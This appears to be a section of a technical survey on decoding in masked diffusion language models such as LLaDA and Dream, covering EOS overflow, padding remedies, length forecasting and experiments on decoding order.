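In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) named the failure EOS overflow. They gave LLaDA-8B-Instruct the same questions on canvases of different lengths and found that its answers got shorter as the canvas grew. When asked for a recursive factorial function in Python, the model wrote a complete one on a canvas of 128 blanks, but on a canvas of 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS.

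The table gives accuracy on a canvas of 1,024 tokens without block decoding, with the average number of tokens before the first EOS in brackets. The MATH and GSM8K figures come from random samples of more than 100 problems each.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.1% (1.4) | 3.0% (1.2) | 11.0% (7.5) |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 0.0% (1.8) | 60.6% (91.6) | 24.4% (16.6) |

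Except for Dream on GSM8K, the models wrote almost nothing. The commitment order also changed, with EOS making up a larger share of the first half of LLaDA's commitments as the canvas got longer. Even before decoding starts, when the canvas is empty, LLaDA's probability for EOS rises steeply towards the right-hand end, where it comes close to 1.

### What padding teaches the model

LLaDA and Dream are trained on answers padded with EOS, so the same token both ends an answer and fills the space after it. In masked diffusion models, tokens can attend to the padding on their right, and the loss includes it. Autoregressive models often use the same padding without harm, because their tokens can't attend to anything on their right and the loss usually leaves padding out.

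Let $F(m)$ be the share of training answers with at most $m$ tokens before the first EOS. Position $i$ holds EOS whenever the answer has at most $i-1$ tokens, so the share of training answers with EOS at position $i$ is $F(i-1)$, which rises towards 1 as $i$ increases. When the whole answer is still masked, a model that has learned the training data well should give EOS about this probability at position $i$, on average.

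Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *VoidPadding*. They tuned the LLaDA base model with EOS padding, hid whole responses while leaving the prompts visible, and measured the probability of EOS at each position up to 1,024. The resulting curve nearly matched $F(i-1)$.

The match does not mean that the model ignores the prompt. If the model predicted the exact length of every answer, its EOS probability would be 0 up to the end of each answer and 1 after it, and the average over all prompts would still be $F(i-1)$.

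### Two stages of overflow

Liu and colleagues followed one run of LLaDA-8B-Instruct on an undivided 512-token canvas and saw two stages. First, the model filled in EOS tokens at the far end, where their probability was very high from the start. Then EOS tokens spread leftward into the space that the answer needed.

They describe the stages with two theorems. Let $B$ be the block length, $L$ the canvas length, and $r$ the first position at which EOS is more likely than not:

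$$r=\min\{i:F(i-1)>1/2\}$$

The first theorem covers the tail. If the first block reaches it ($r\le B$), the program commits EOS at every position from $r$ to $B$ that it selects. The second covers the spread. Once positions $r$ to $L$ all hold EOS, the program also commits EOS at any earlier position $i$ that it selects, provided that

$$2F(i-1)>F(r-1)$$

The first theorem holds because the program always takes the most probable token, and a token with a probability above 1/2 is always the most probable. For the second, if every position from $r$ onward is EOS, the answer has at most $r-1$ tokens. Among training answers that short, the share with EOS at position $i$ is $F(i-1)/F(r-1)$, which is above 1/2 exactly when the condition holds.

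Both results rest on idealised assumptions. The model's EOS probability must equal $F(i-1)$ exactly for every prompt when the canvas is empty, and the corresponding share among the shorter training answers once the tail is in place. The canvas must also be long enough to contain a tail. Neither result accounts for words the program has already committed, even though a word at position 150 would rule out every answer shorter than 150 tokens.

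### A worked example

Suppose training answers are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 400 tokens, so that $F(m)=m/400$. EOS is more likely than not at position $i$ once $i-1$ exceeds 200, so the first tail starts at position 202. With that tail in place, the answer can have at most 201 tokens, and EOS becomes more likely than not from position 102.

| Round | Longest answer still possible | EOS more likely than not from position |
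|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 202 |
| 2 | 201 | 102 |
| 3 | 101 | 52 |
| 4 | 51 | 27 |
| 5 | 26 | 15 |

The process stops after nine rounds at position 3, which leaves room for two tokens, although the average training answer has about 200. The first round cuts the canvas close to the median length, which is a reasonable guess. Each later round is conditioned on the previous cut, so it takes the median of only the shorter answers that remain.

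The example also shows why a longer canvas makes early EOS tokens more of a problem. On a canvas of 128 blanks, the probability of EOS is at most 127/400, or about 0.32, and words beside the prompt can easily have a higher probability. On a canvas of 512, the last 112 positions have an EOS probability of 1. A program that commits one token per step would fill in padding for its first 112 steps.

The theorems specify which token the program commits at a position it selects, but not which position it selects. The same calculation can fill this gap. If the leftmost EOS is at position $j$, the probability of EOS just to its left is

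$$\frac{F(j-2)}{F(j-1)}=\frac{j-2}{j-1}$$

This probability is 0.995 at the edge of the first tail and still 0.90 when only ten positions remain in front of the tail. The blank beside the tail therefore nearly always has a high score, so low-confidence remasking keeps choosing it. The words next to the prompt also score highly, so positions at both ends of the canvas are candidates for selection, which fits the U-shaped order recorded for LLaDA. Each committed word limits how far EOS can spread.

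The answer collapses further when the model is more uncertain about its length. If a prompt narrowed the range to 181–220 tokens, the first tail would again start at position 202, but the end-of-sequence tokens would spread back only to position 183, leaving room for 182 tokens. Overflow pushes the answer towards the shortest length in the model's predicted range, which does serious damage only when that range is wide.

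### Runs of EOS in Dream

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, recorded a similar pattern in Dream. They gave it trip-planning problems on a 256-token canvas and counted how many tokens other than EOS it had filled in after each step. The count rose, stayed flat for many steps, and then rose again, because Dream filled in EOS tokens over several long runs of steps and content in between.

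A single long run of EOS tokens at the start of decoding could come from the first stage alone, since the model is already nearly certain of EOS throughout the tail when every position is masked. Several separate runs fit the competition between the two ends better, because each EOS makes the token to its left easier to predict.

Runs of EOS tokens also waste time when the program commits only one token per step. Chen and colleagues changed the rule to favour tokens whose predictions stay stable over several steps and to commit up to four tokens at once. The average number of steps fell from 256 to 75, partly because the program got through the EOS runs faster, and accuracy rose from 15.1 to 19.0 percent.

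### Tests on LLaDA

Block decoding is a first test, because short blocks keep the program from filling in the tail early. Liu and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct on a 512-token canvas with five block lengths, using MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Test set | Blocks of 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.72% | 76.80% | 70.96% | 44.96% | 28.43% |
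| MATH500 | 39.00% | 39.60% | 37.60% | 30.60% | 16.60% |
| MBPP | 42.81% | 41.48% | 39.12% | 33.98% | 37.68% |
| HumanEval | 43.90% | 42.68% | 43.90% | 42.07% | 44.51% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 76.80 percent with blocks of 64 to 28.43 percent with a single block. To check whether EOS caused the drop, the team also ran the single block with EOS banned. Accuracy rose to 70.66 percent, which shows that the model can handle a block this large and that EOS causes most of the loss. That figure counts only the first answer in each text, since the model had no way to stop and often repeated its reasoning and gave further answers.

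As they stand, the theorems don't fit the results on HumanEval, where accuracy hardly changes with block length. They use one distribution of lengths for every prompt, so they predict the same overflow on every task. LLaDA's EOS probabilities must therefore depend on the prompt. A programming problem may narrow the range of likely lengths, or it may make the first lines of code so predictable that the model fills them in before EOS can spread. This protection is limited, since the model solved only 11.0 percent of HumanEval on the 1,024-token canvas that Kim and colleagues used.

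Banning EOS removes both stages. To separate them, Liu and colleagues repeated the run in which they had seen overflow, but hid each EOS from the network's attention as soon as the program committed it. The program still committed EOS at the far end, but EOS did not spread from there, and the model reached the correct answer. They conclude that the second stage, the spread, causes most of the damage.

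This is the most direct evidence for the second stage, but it comes from a single prompt. Hiding the tokens also hides their positions from the network, so the model was in effect working on a shorter canvas. A control could hide the same number of positions while they are still blank. If overflow continued, the EOS tokens themselves would have to be the cause.

### Changing the padding

Kim and colleagues tested the role of padding by tuning two copies of the LLaDA base model on the same 500,000 examples with identical settings. One copy had ordinary EOS padding. The other had Rainbow Padding, in which a single EOS ends the answer and seven different padding tokens follow in a repeating cycle. The table shows accuracy on a canvas of 1,024 tokens, with average answer length in brackets.

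| Padding | Blocks | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS | 1 | 0.9% (1.4) | 40.2% (10.6) | 20.7% (13.7) |
| EOS | 16 | 25.7% (305.4) | 76.5% (119.4) | 41.5% (100.8) |
| Rainbow | 1 | 34.3% (285.7) | 79.6% (115.7) | 40.2% (129.3) |
| Rainbow | 16 | 34.3% (284.4) | 78.0% (115.8) | 39.6% (130.7) |

The two copies also filled the canvas in different orders. On GSM8K, the model with EOS padding filled much of the tail early and left words near the beginning masked until late. The model with Rainbow Padding wrote the answer first and the padding afterwards. Since nothing else differed, the padding must have caused the early EOS tokens.

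The cycle works because the model cannot predict where the cycle will start. On an empty canvas, a distant blank almost certainly holds padding, but which of the seven padding tokens belongs there depends on where the answer ends. An even split would give each token a probability of about 0.14, and the team found that none exceeded 0.2 at the first step. The program therefore starts with words the model predicts with more confidence. Once one padding token is filled in, the model can predict the others from the cycle, so the method mainly prevents the first stage.

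### Is the double role of EOS to blame?

Both teams attribute overflow to EOS serving as both end marker and padding, but their own experiments suggest that this is only part of the cause. Kim and colleagues also trained a model in which one EOS ends the answer and a single separate token provides all the padding. Although this completely separates the two roles, the model scored only 15.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 40.2 percent with EOS padding. With three padding tokens in the cycle, it scored 58.3 percent.

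VoidPadding supports the same conclusion. It ends each training answer with one EOS and fills the remaining space with a new token, VOID, which the model may not generate. When Liu and colleagues lifted this ban for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.06 percent with blocks of 32 tokens but 14.40 percent with a single block. VOID was now causing the problem that EOS causes in the original model.

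Any token that reliably fills the tail can therefore cause overflow, whatever else it means. Separating the roles still helps on some tasks. The model with a single padding token scored 21.9 percent on MATH, compared with 0.9 percent for EOS padding. Separation also makes a ban much less harmful, because the model can still end an answer with EOS when VOID is banned. If EOS is also the padding token, banning it removes the model's only way to end an answer.

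### What the remedies cost

Block decoding needs no new training and remains the usual workaround. For example, *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses blocks of 12 during training to avoid "terse, stilted responses". The drawback is that the blocks impose a left-to-right order.

Making EOS less likely during decoding also requires no training, but the model then tends to keep writing after it has finished its answer. In one example from Kim and colleagues, LLaDA solved a problem about the slope of a line, then invented new problems and solved those until the canvas was full.

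Changing the padding requires some training. Kim and colleagues adapted the finished instruction models in about six hours on two GPUs. This raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy on the long canvas from 3.0 to 72.7 percent. Liu and colleagues later compared the methods on a canvas of 512 tokens, using the same data for both kinds of padding. The table shows the average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP.

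| Model | Padding | Blocks of 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | original | 50.14% | 47.90% | 31.81% |
| LLaDA | Rainbow | 48.59% | 48.43% | 43.22% |
| LLaDA | VOID | 51.13% | 51.73% | 48.16% |
| Dream | original | 55.10% | 41.62% | 30.40% |
| Dream | Rainbow | 57.89% | 56.55% | 45.34% |
| Dream | VOID | 60.45% | 60.56% | 59.62% |

Rainbow Padding lowered accuracy on MATH500 even where overflow was not a problem. With blocks of 64, LLaDA fell from 39.6 to 33.2 percent and Dream from 43.2 to 33.6 percent. The training data can't fully explain the drop, because the VOID versions trained on the same examples scored 40.6 percent for LLaDA and 44.0 percent for Dream.

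Rainbow Padding may also make it harder for a model to stop. In the original experiments, the Dream base model tuned with Rainbow Padding averaged 942 tokens before the first EOS on MATH with a 1,024-token canvas, and 470 with a 512-token canvas. It either kept writing or moved on to padding without placing an EOS first. This problem would not be visible from accuracy alone, since the model got 34.3 percent of the problems right on the longer canvas.

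VoidPadding did not remove the weakness everywhere either. With VoidPadding, LLaDA's score on MATH500 still dropped from 40.6 percent with blocks of 64 tokens to 27.6 percent with a single block. Its average HumanEval score was also about two points below the original model's.

The method also depends on a rule that stops the program once no blanks remain before the leftmost EOS and discards the rest of the canvas. Without this rule, the program would have to fill the unused space with ordinary tokens, because it isn't allowed to use VOID. LLaDA's accuracy on HumanEval with blocks of 64 would then fall from 41.5 to 20.7 percent. With early stopping, Dream also needed an average of 157 passes through the network on GSM8K instead of 512.

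A simpler remedy is to keep the padding but train the model on less of it. In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid only the answer and the first 16 EOS tokens after it, leaving the remaining padding visible. They report that this cured early stopping, but they do not compare it with ordinary training. Their LLaDA experiments also used blocks of 32, which already protect against overflow, so it is unclear how much the change in training contributed. iLLaDA avoids the problem by training without padding.

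### EOS in the final block

Overflow can also occur on a smaller scale, within a block. Zhong and colleagues interpret the drop in Kendall's τ in the final block of LLaDA2-flash as a "generate-EOS-then-backfill" strategy, in which the model first marks the end and then fills in the words before it. This does limited harm in short blocks, since with blocks of 32 tokens, even an EOS at the start of a block leaves the earlier blocks intact.

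The drop in τ fits this reading but doesn't establish it, because LLaDA2-flash can commit many tokens in one step. For example, the final block might have 32 positions, with the last words of the answer in 12 of them and EOS in the other 20.

| Order in the final block | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Words from left to right, then each EOS from left to right | 1 |
| Words from left to right, then all EOS in one step | 0.62 |
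| All EOS in one step, then words from left to right | −0.35 |

Filling in the padding all at once lowers τ from 1 to 0.62 even if the program writes every word first. A negative τ would be much better evidence of backfilling. The simplest check would be to compare the step that fills in the first EOS with the steps that fill in the words before it.

If LLaDA2-flash does backfill, calling this a "strategy" may be too strong. The mechanism behind overflow would produce the same order, since the end of the final block is easy to predict once most of the answer is filled in.

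### EOS as an estimate of length

On an empty canvas, the probability of EOS at position $i$ is the model's probability that the answer has fewer than $i$ tokens. The whole curve therefore amounts to a forecast of the answer's length. With $q_i$ for the EOS probability at position $i$, the forecast probability of an answer with exactly $m$ tokens is

$$\Pr(\ell=m)=q_{m+1}-q_m$$

*Beyond Fixed* (2025) provides evidence that this forecast depends on the prompt. The paper measures the average EOS confidence at the end of a 128-token canvas after the model's first prediction, and finds that it is much higher for problems that fit on the canvas than for problems that need more space. A model that had learned only the general distribution of lengths would not show this difference.

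The paper's method, DAEDAL, uses the forecast to choose the length of the canvas before decoding begins. It starts with a short canvas and runs the network once. If EOS confidence at the end is below a threshold, it adds blanks and runs the network again, until the confidence passes the threshold or the canvas reaches a maximum length. Another method, ρ-EOS, also uses the EOS signal to adjust the canvas. VoidPadding's version, VoidExpansion, uses the probability of VOID in the last 16 positions.

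Liu and colleagues compared the three on LLaDA in two settings. Scores are averages over the same four test sets as before.

| Method | Canvas starts at 64, blocks of 32 | Canvas starts at 256, blocks of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-EOS | 45.50% | 40.94% |
| DAEDAL | 50.77% | 23.46% |
| VoidExpansion | 51.34% | 50.04% |

The original model averages 39.38 percent with a fixed canvas of 64, so all three methods benefit from the forecast in the first setting. In the second setting, DAEDAL's average falls to 23.46 percent and its GSM8K accuracy to 13.12 percent. DAEDAL still decodes with the original model, whose EOS tokens can spread through a large block even if the canvas is a suitable length.

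The length forecast is therefore useful as long as the program only reads it. When the program commits EOS tokens based on the forecast, a rough estimate becomes a fixed limit, and later predictions can shorten the answer but not lengthen it. The EOS probabilities on the empty canvas thus show the length the model first expected more accurately than an early EOS in a finished run does. A model can estimate how long an answer will be without having settled any of its words, so whether such a forecast counts as a plan is a separate question.

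## Experiments that alter single tokens or their scores

In a recorded run, the model's probabilities, the tokens already on the canvas and the ranking rule all affect the order at the same time. The experiments in this section change one of these factors and let the decoder choose the rest of the order, so researchers can establish causes that they could only infer from recordings.

### Inserting a meaningless token

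For 100 GSM8K problems, Huang and colleagues put a single token on the empty canvas before decoding began. The token was a space, "the" or a full stop, placed a quarter or three quarters of the way along, which is about position 64 or 192 on their usual canvas of 256 tokens. They then filled the remaining blanks using the standard rule.

Decoding still started at the two ends of the canvas, and now also at the inserted token. It spread from all three places to the neighbouring blanks. The pattern was the same for each of the three tokens.

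Moving a space from position 64 to position 192 moves one of the places where the model starts to write, even though the space has nothing to do with the problem. Being next to a visible token is therefore enough for a blank to be filled early. This means that early commitments need not show what the model has computed about the answer, since they should then appear where the important parts of the answer will be.

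*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) supports this with a different test, which varied the positions of the masked question and the relevant information in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the two were close together, wherever in the prompt they were. Dream also did better when the information was to the left of the blank. The paper suggests the training loss as a possible cause, because its $1/t$ weight gives each hidden token the most influence when most of the surrounding text is visible.

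The insertion experiment shows where the model starts, but not whether it writes something different. The model could write the same calculation in every run and only start with a different part of it. The inserted tokens also carry a little information. A full stop at position 64 means a sentence probably ends there, so even a model with exact probabilities would be more confident about the blanks beside it. A useful control would insert a token that matters, such as a correct intermediate result, and compare how decoding spreads from it.

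### Randomising only the first step

In *Early Decisions Matter*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed which positions were filled first, without supplying any text. At the first step, their program picked blanks at random and filled them with the model's own best guesses, then followed the standard rule for the remaining steps. LLaDA-8B-Instruct had 32 steps to fill a canvas of 256 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

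| Positions at the first step | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 46.6 | 19.2 | 42.2 | 71.2 |
| Random | 52.6 | 17.6 | 30.1 | 48.3 |

The team attributes the GSM8K gain to a random start that avoids committing the end-of-sequence (EOS) token first. In Sudoku, where the worked example in the prompt fixes the layout of the answer, a random start made results much worse. Randomising the positions at step 9, 17 or 25 instead of the first step also made GSM8K results much worse.

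To measure how much the opening steps determine the result, the team generated 256 runs per GSM8K problem that differed only in their first positions. They sorted the runs by whether the answer was right, kept the first four steps of up to 16 runs of each kind, and reran the remaining steps with randomly sampled tokens. Openings from correct runs led to the right answer 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.1 percent for openings from incorrect runs. Some of this gap may reflect problem difficulty, because easy problems supply few openings from incorrect runs and hard problems supply few from correct runs. Comparing openings within each problem would remove this effect.

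A randomly chosen starting position can't reflect a plan in the model. Its effect on the result shows that early tokens constrain later ones, which would happen with or without a plan.

### Planting or removing a word that matters

One early word can also determine the gender of a story's main character. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, asked LLaDA and Dream for short stories about people in 60 occupations. They ran the network once before any of the story was filled in, to find the position near the beginning where a subject pronoun was most likely. They inserted "she", "he" or "they" there and then ran the ordinary decoder. The main character's gender matched the inserted pronoun in 99 percent of LLaDA's stories and 98 percent of Dream's.

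One token was enough to override whatever the model had predicted about the character. This is consistent with a network that recomputes its predictions from the canvas at each step. The model may still have had a plan for the character's gender, but any such plan must have been easy to revise.

*Focus on the Core* (2026) did the reverse and hid numbers and names that were already in the context. The model's confidence in related numbers and names then fell sharply. Content tokens therefore raise the model's confidence in one another through their meaning, an effect that closeness to a visible token alone would not produce.

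The effect of removing tokens also depends on when they are removed. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) gave the LLaDA base model short Wikipedia passages with 40 percent of the tokens masked and let it restore them in 32 steps. Partway through, Lu masked 20 percent of the tokens again. Re-masking at step 2 lowered the final accuracy by 3.1 points, with nearly all of the loss at positions that had not been re-masked. Re-masking between steps 15 and 18 caused the largest loss, 11.0 points, but 99.7 percent of that loss was at the re-masked positions.

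The model's predictions had settled after three to five steps on average, so by the middle of the run, changing a token was unlikely to affect much else. This may explain why early tokens seemed to shape the whole text and later ones only themselves. The passages also began with most of their text visible, so the task was closer to repairing a text than to writing one.

### Holding back trivial tokens

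In the salary problem described earlier, an early comma prevented the model from writing 700. Huang and colleagues tested whether such tokens do harm in general by adding a rejection rule to the decoder and running it on GSM8K.

1. The program selects the most confident blank as usual.
2. If the proposed token is on the list of trivial tokens, the program rejects the selection with probability $p$.
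3. After a rejection, it selects again from the blanks whose proposals are not on the list.

At $p=0$ this is the standard rule. Higher values delay trivial tokens without banning them, since a rejected blank stays empty and the program can fill it later. Accuracy rose steadily as $p$ increased.

If early commas and line breaks outlined a useful plan, delaying them should have lowered accuracy. However, the experiment lacks a control in which the program rejects the same number of selections regardless of the token. Random starting positions also raised accuracy on GSM8K, so almost any departure from the standard order might help there.

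Ranking tokens by the model's confidence clearly favors trivial ones. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) grouped the tokens in a set of reasoning problems by frequency and averaged LLaDA's confidence in each group. The average rose from 0.68 for the rarest group to 0.88 for the most common, which included "the" and "of".

### Weighting position and frequency

Huang and colleagues then built a decoder called UNCODE, which corrects for both the U-shaped order and the preference for common tokens. It multiplies the confidence $c_i$ at position $i$ by two weights:

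$$\tilde s_i=e^{-\kappa i}\cdot\min\big(-\log f(\hat x_i),\,10\big)\cdot c_i$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the proposed token and $f(\hat x_i)$ is its share of all tokens in a large sample of web text. The first weight favours positions on the left, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly. The second favours rare tokens. The team used $\kappa=0.25$ for most tasks, 0.5 for Countdown and 0 for Sudoku.

With natural logarithms, a token that makes up 5 percent of the web text has a frequency weight of 3.0, and any token rarer than about one in 22,000 has the maximum weight of 10. Rarity can therefore raise a token's score to a little over three times that of a very common one. The position weight has a much stronger effect. At $\kappa=0.25$, it lowers the score by 22 percent for each place further right, so a rare word can outrank a "the" predicted with equal confidence only if the rare word is at most four places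 further right.

In the salary problem, the position weight alone would have switched the choice from the comma to the digit. The comma is one place further right, which reduces its score from 0.79 to 0.62 on the digit's scale, just below the digit's 0.63. Huang and colleagues attribute UNCODE's correct answer to the suppression of trivial tokens, but this example doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the position weight.

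The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The average covers seven tests.

| Ranking score | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH500 | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59.1 | 27.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Confidence and frequency | 59.7 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| UNCODE | 79.2 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 29.8 | 42.7 |

The frequency weight alone barely helps on GSM8K and seriously hurts performance on HumanEval and MATH500. The end-of-sequence token (EOS) may be the reason, because if it was rare in the web sample, it would get the maximum weight of 10, which would make overflow worse. The paper reports two different averages for this version, 28.3 percent and, in the ablation study, 34.9 percent. In either case, most of UNCODE's gain depends on the position weight. In the ablation study, adding the frequency weight to the position weight raises the average by only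 2.3 points.

The overall average depends on choosing a suitable $\kappa$ for each task. With $\kappa=0.25$ for every task, it drops to 38.3 percent, mainly because accuracy on Sudoku falls to 0.2 percent. UNCODE also helps Dream, whose average rises from 27.2 to 40.1 percent. These results show that the standard order works poorly on many tasks, but they provide little evidence about trivial tokens in particular.

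*Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (2026) accounts more directly for how useful a token is. Its score penalises early punctuation and formatting and favours blanks that, once filled, could reduce uncertainty in the unfilled positions around them.

### Fine-tuning moves the full stop forward

Wang and colleagues changed the model's weights but kept the same decoding rule. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They made five passes over the training examples of WebNLG, a task that involves turning facts into sentences. They then recorded the model's runs again, with steps scaled from 0 to 1 as before.

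| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step of the first full stop | 0.720 | 0.385 |
| Median step of the first full stop | 0.891 | 0.484 |
| Content committed before the first full stop | 60.9% | 17.8% |
| Full stops per answer | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| Answer length in tokens | 21.8 | 20.3 |

An answer with more full stops is more likely to have an early one by chance. That can't explain the whole shift, because the average step for all full stops after fine-tuning, 0.522, is also well below 0.720.

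Wang and colleagues found that when an early, misplaced full stop left too little room, the model left out facts, and when it left too much, the model invented material. The prompt asked for one sentence, but the average answer now contained more than two full stops.

Fine-tuning on many short descriptions of the same kind may have made the position of the full stop easier to predict by concentrating its probability on fewer positions. The standard rule would then select one of them sooner. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the experiment shows that a modest amount of training can change the order substantially.

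### Scaling down structural tokens

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues multiply the confidence of full stops, EOS and end-of-turn markers by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before ranking the blanks. At $\lambda=0.5$, a full stop with a confidence of 0.90 drops to 0.45 and ranks below a name with 0.50. They decided against a minimum confidence for all tokens because structural tokens have the highest confidence early on, so a threshold would hold back content tokens first.

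The table shows the results for the fine-tuned model. BLEU-4 measures how closely an answer matches human reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| $\lambda$ | First full stop | Mean step of EOS | Content before first full stop | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.385 | 0.344 | 17.8% | 44.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.414 | 0.430 | 37.6% | 45.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.436 | 0.579 | 64.9% | 47.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.639 | 89.9% | 45.0 |

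Between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the first full stop moves back only slightly, while the share of content before it more than triples. This is probably because EOS is delayed. The model used many of its early steps to fill in EOS at $\lambda=1$, and it uses them to fill in content at $\lambda=0.5$.

Holding back structural tokens makes the order more like that of the autoregressive LLaMA. Wang and colleagues explain that the model uses these tokens as anchors for later content, and is less confident about distant positions without them. Conversely, in the insertion experiment, adding a full stop created a new place for decoding to start. Much of the model's ability to jump ahead on this task therefore seems to depend on a few easily predicted tokens.

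The size of the improvement is uncertain. The table comparing values of $\lambda$ gives a BLEU-4 of 47.2 for LLaDA at $\lambda=0.5$, while the paper's main results give 53.7 for what appears to be the same setting. The gain over $\lambda=1$ is either 2.9 or 9.4 points, and the abstract uses the larger figure. A breakdown by number of facts supports the larger figure, since the model scores above 50 in every group.

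Other measures are less favourable. When the language model Qwen 3.6 compared answers in pairs, the version with $\lambda=0.5$ received a slightly lower overall rating than the version with $\lambda=1$ (1489 against 1513, each with a standard deviation of about 28). The fluency rating fell from 1451 to 1371. One printed answer with $\lambda=0.5$ states the area of Brazil twice. Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning and scaling only on LLaDA-8B, in single runs.

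### Scoring the blank or the drawn token

A one-line change to the score can alter the text. Above temperature zero, LLaDA's rule ranks each blank by the probability of the token the program drew for it. The program therefore tends to discard unlikely draws, so the likelier token can still be drawn at the next step. Che and colleagues replaced this score with the probability of the blank's most probable token, regardless of which token the program had drawn. In one step of a LLaDA run, a blank for which the program had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28 under the original rule and 3rd under the new one.

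To measure the effect, they compared the stories with the model's prediction on the empty canvas. Let $b$ be the predicted probability that the main character is a woman and $s$ the share of stories in which she is. They fitted

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If the stories followed the prediction exactly, $\alpha$ would be 0 and $\beta$ would be 1. A $\beta$ above 1 means that decoding exaggerates whichever gender the model gives a higher probability. Changing the score lowered $\beta$ from 1.80 to 1.53 for LLaDA and from 2.97 to 2.33 for Dream. The temperature of 0.5, which itself favours likely tokens, helps keep $\beta$ above 1 for both models.

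Exaggeration can't explain every difference. In stories about a manager, LLaDA assigned a 66 percent probability to the manager being a woman before any text was filled in, but only 21 percent of the finished stories had a woman manager. Favouring the likelier option would have raised the share of women.

Che and colleagues trace such shifts towards men to the words the model fills in before the first pronoun. They tested this on LLaDA with prompts for which the model's initial prediction of the main character's gender was close to even. They had the model fill in the early context either in order of confidence or in random order, then finish both sets of stories in the same random order. The main character was a man in 69 percent of the stories when the early context was filled in by confidence, and in 49 percent when it was filled in randomly.

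## Experiments that impose a different order

A program can override the model's ranking of the blanks and fill them from left to right, at random, or in an order chosen by another network. Comparing the results shows how much the order affects the quality of the output.

### Free order against left to right

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of decoding LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Dream and LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA tuned on preference data. The free setting used low-confidence remasking with a canvas of 256 tokens, 256 steps, blocks of 32 tokens and a temperature of 0.6. The strict setting always filled the leftmost blank. The comparison therefore concerns only the order inside each block.

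The team measured Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

At large $k$, this measure gives higher scores to programs whose attempts vary. Suppose two programs both score 40 percent at $k=1$. If one always solves the same 40 percent of problems, it scores 40 percent at every $k$. If the other solves every problem in 40 percent of its attempts, it scores over 99 percent at $k=10$.

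The table shows results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct in percent.

| Order | Attempts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Random | 1 | 43.3 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Free | 128 | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Left to right | 128 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| Random | 128 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 64.9 |

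Free order did slightly better on a single attempt, but left-to-right order was ahead on all four tests after 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, 21.3 percent of the problems (about 35) were solved only in left-to-right order, and 0.6 percent (about one) only in free order. Pass@k also fell steadily as the block length increased.

Ni and colleagues attribute the loss to the words that free order postpones. These most often include "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", after which an argument can go in several directions. When the model writes from left to right, it has to choose one of these words while the entropy at that position is still high, so different attempts take different paths. In free order, it first fills in easier words later in the text. By the time it returns to the skipped word, the later text has largely determined the choice, and the entropy is much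 lower.

This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds. The team therefore had LLaDA write from left to right during training, a method they call JustGRPO, and went back to low-confidence remasking for the test. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6 to 89.1 percent. When training used one fixed random order instead, accuracy reached only 82.2 percent.

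### How the standard rule filters out unlikely tokens

In September 2026, Jeon and colleagues traced most of the lost variety to another cause. Above temperature zero, low-confidence remasking keeps only the most probable of the tokens it samples, so it filters out unlikely ones.

Suppose two blanks, A and B, remain and neither affects the other. The candidates at A have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and those at B have 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, the first step can go as follows.

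| Draw at A | Draw at B | Probability | The program commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| common (0.9) | either | 0.90 | the common token at A |
| rare (0.1) | common (0.6) | 0.06 | the common token at B |
| rare (0.1) | rare (0.4) | 0.04 | the rare token at B |

The rare token at A ranks below either token at B, so the program commits B and draws again for A. The rare token enters the text only if it is drawn twice in a row, so its probability falls from 0.1 to $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. B's rarer token still appears 40 percent of the time. For A, the filter has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.48.

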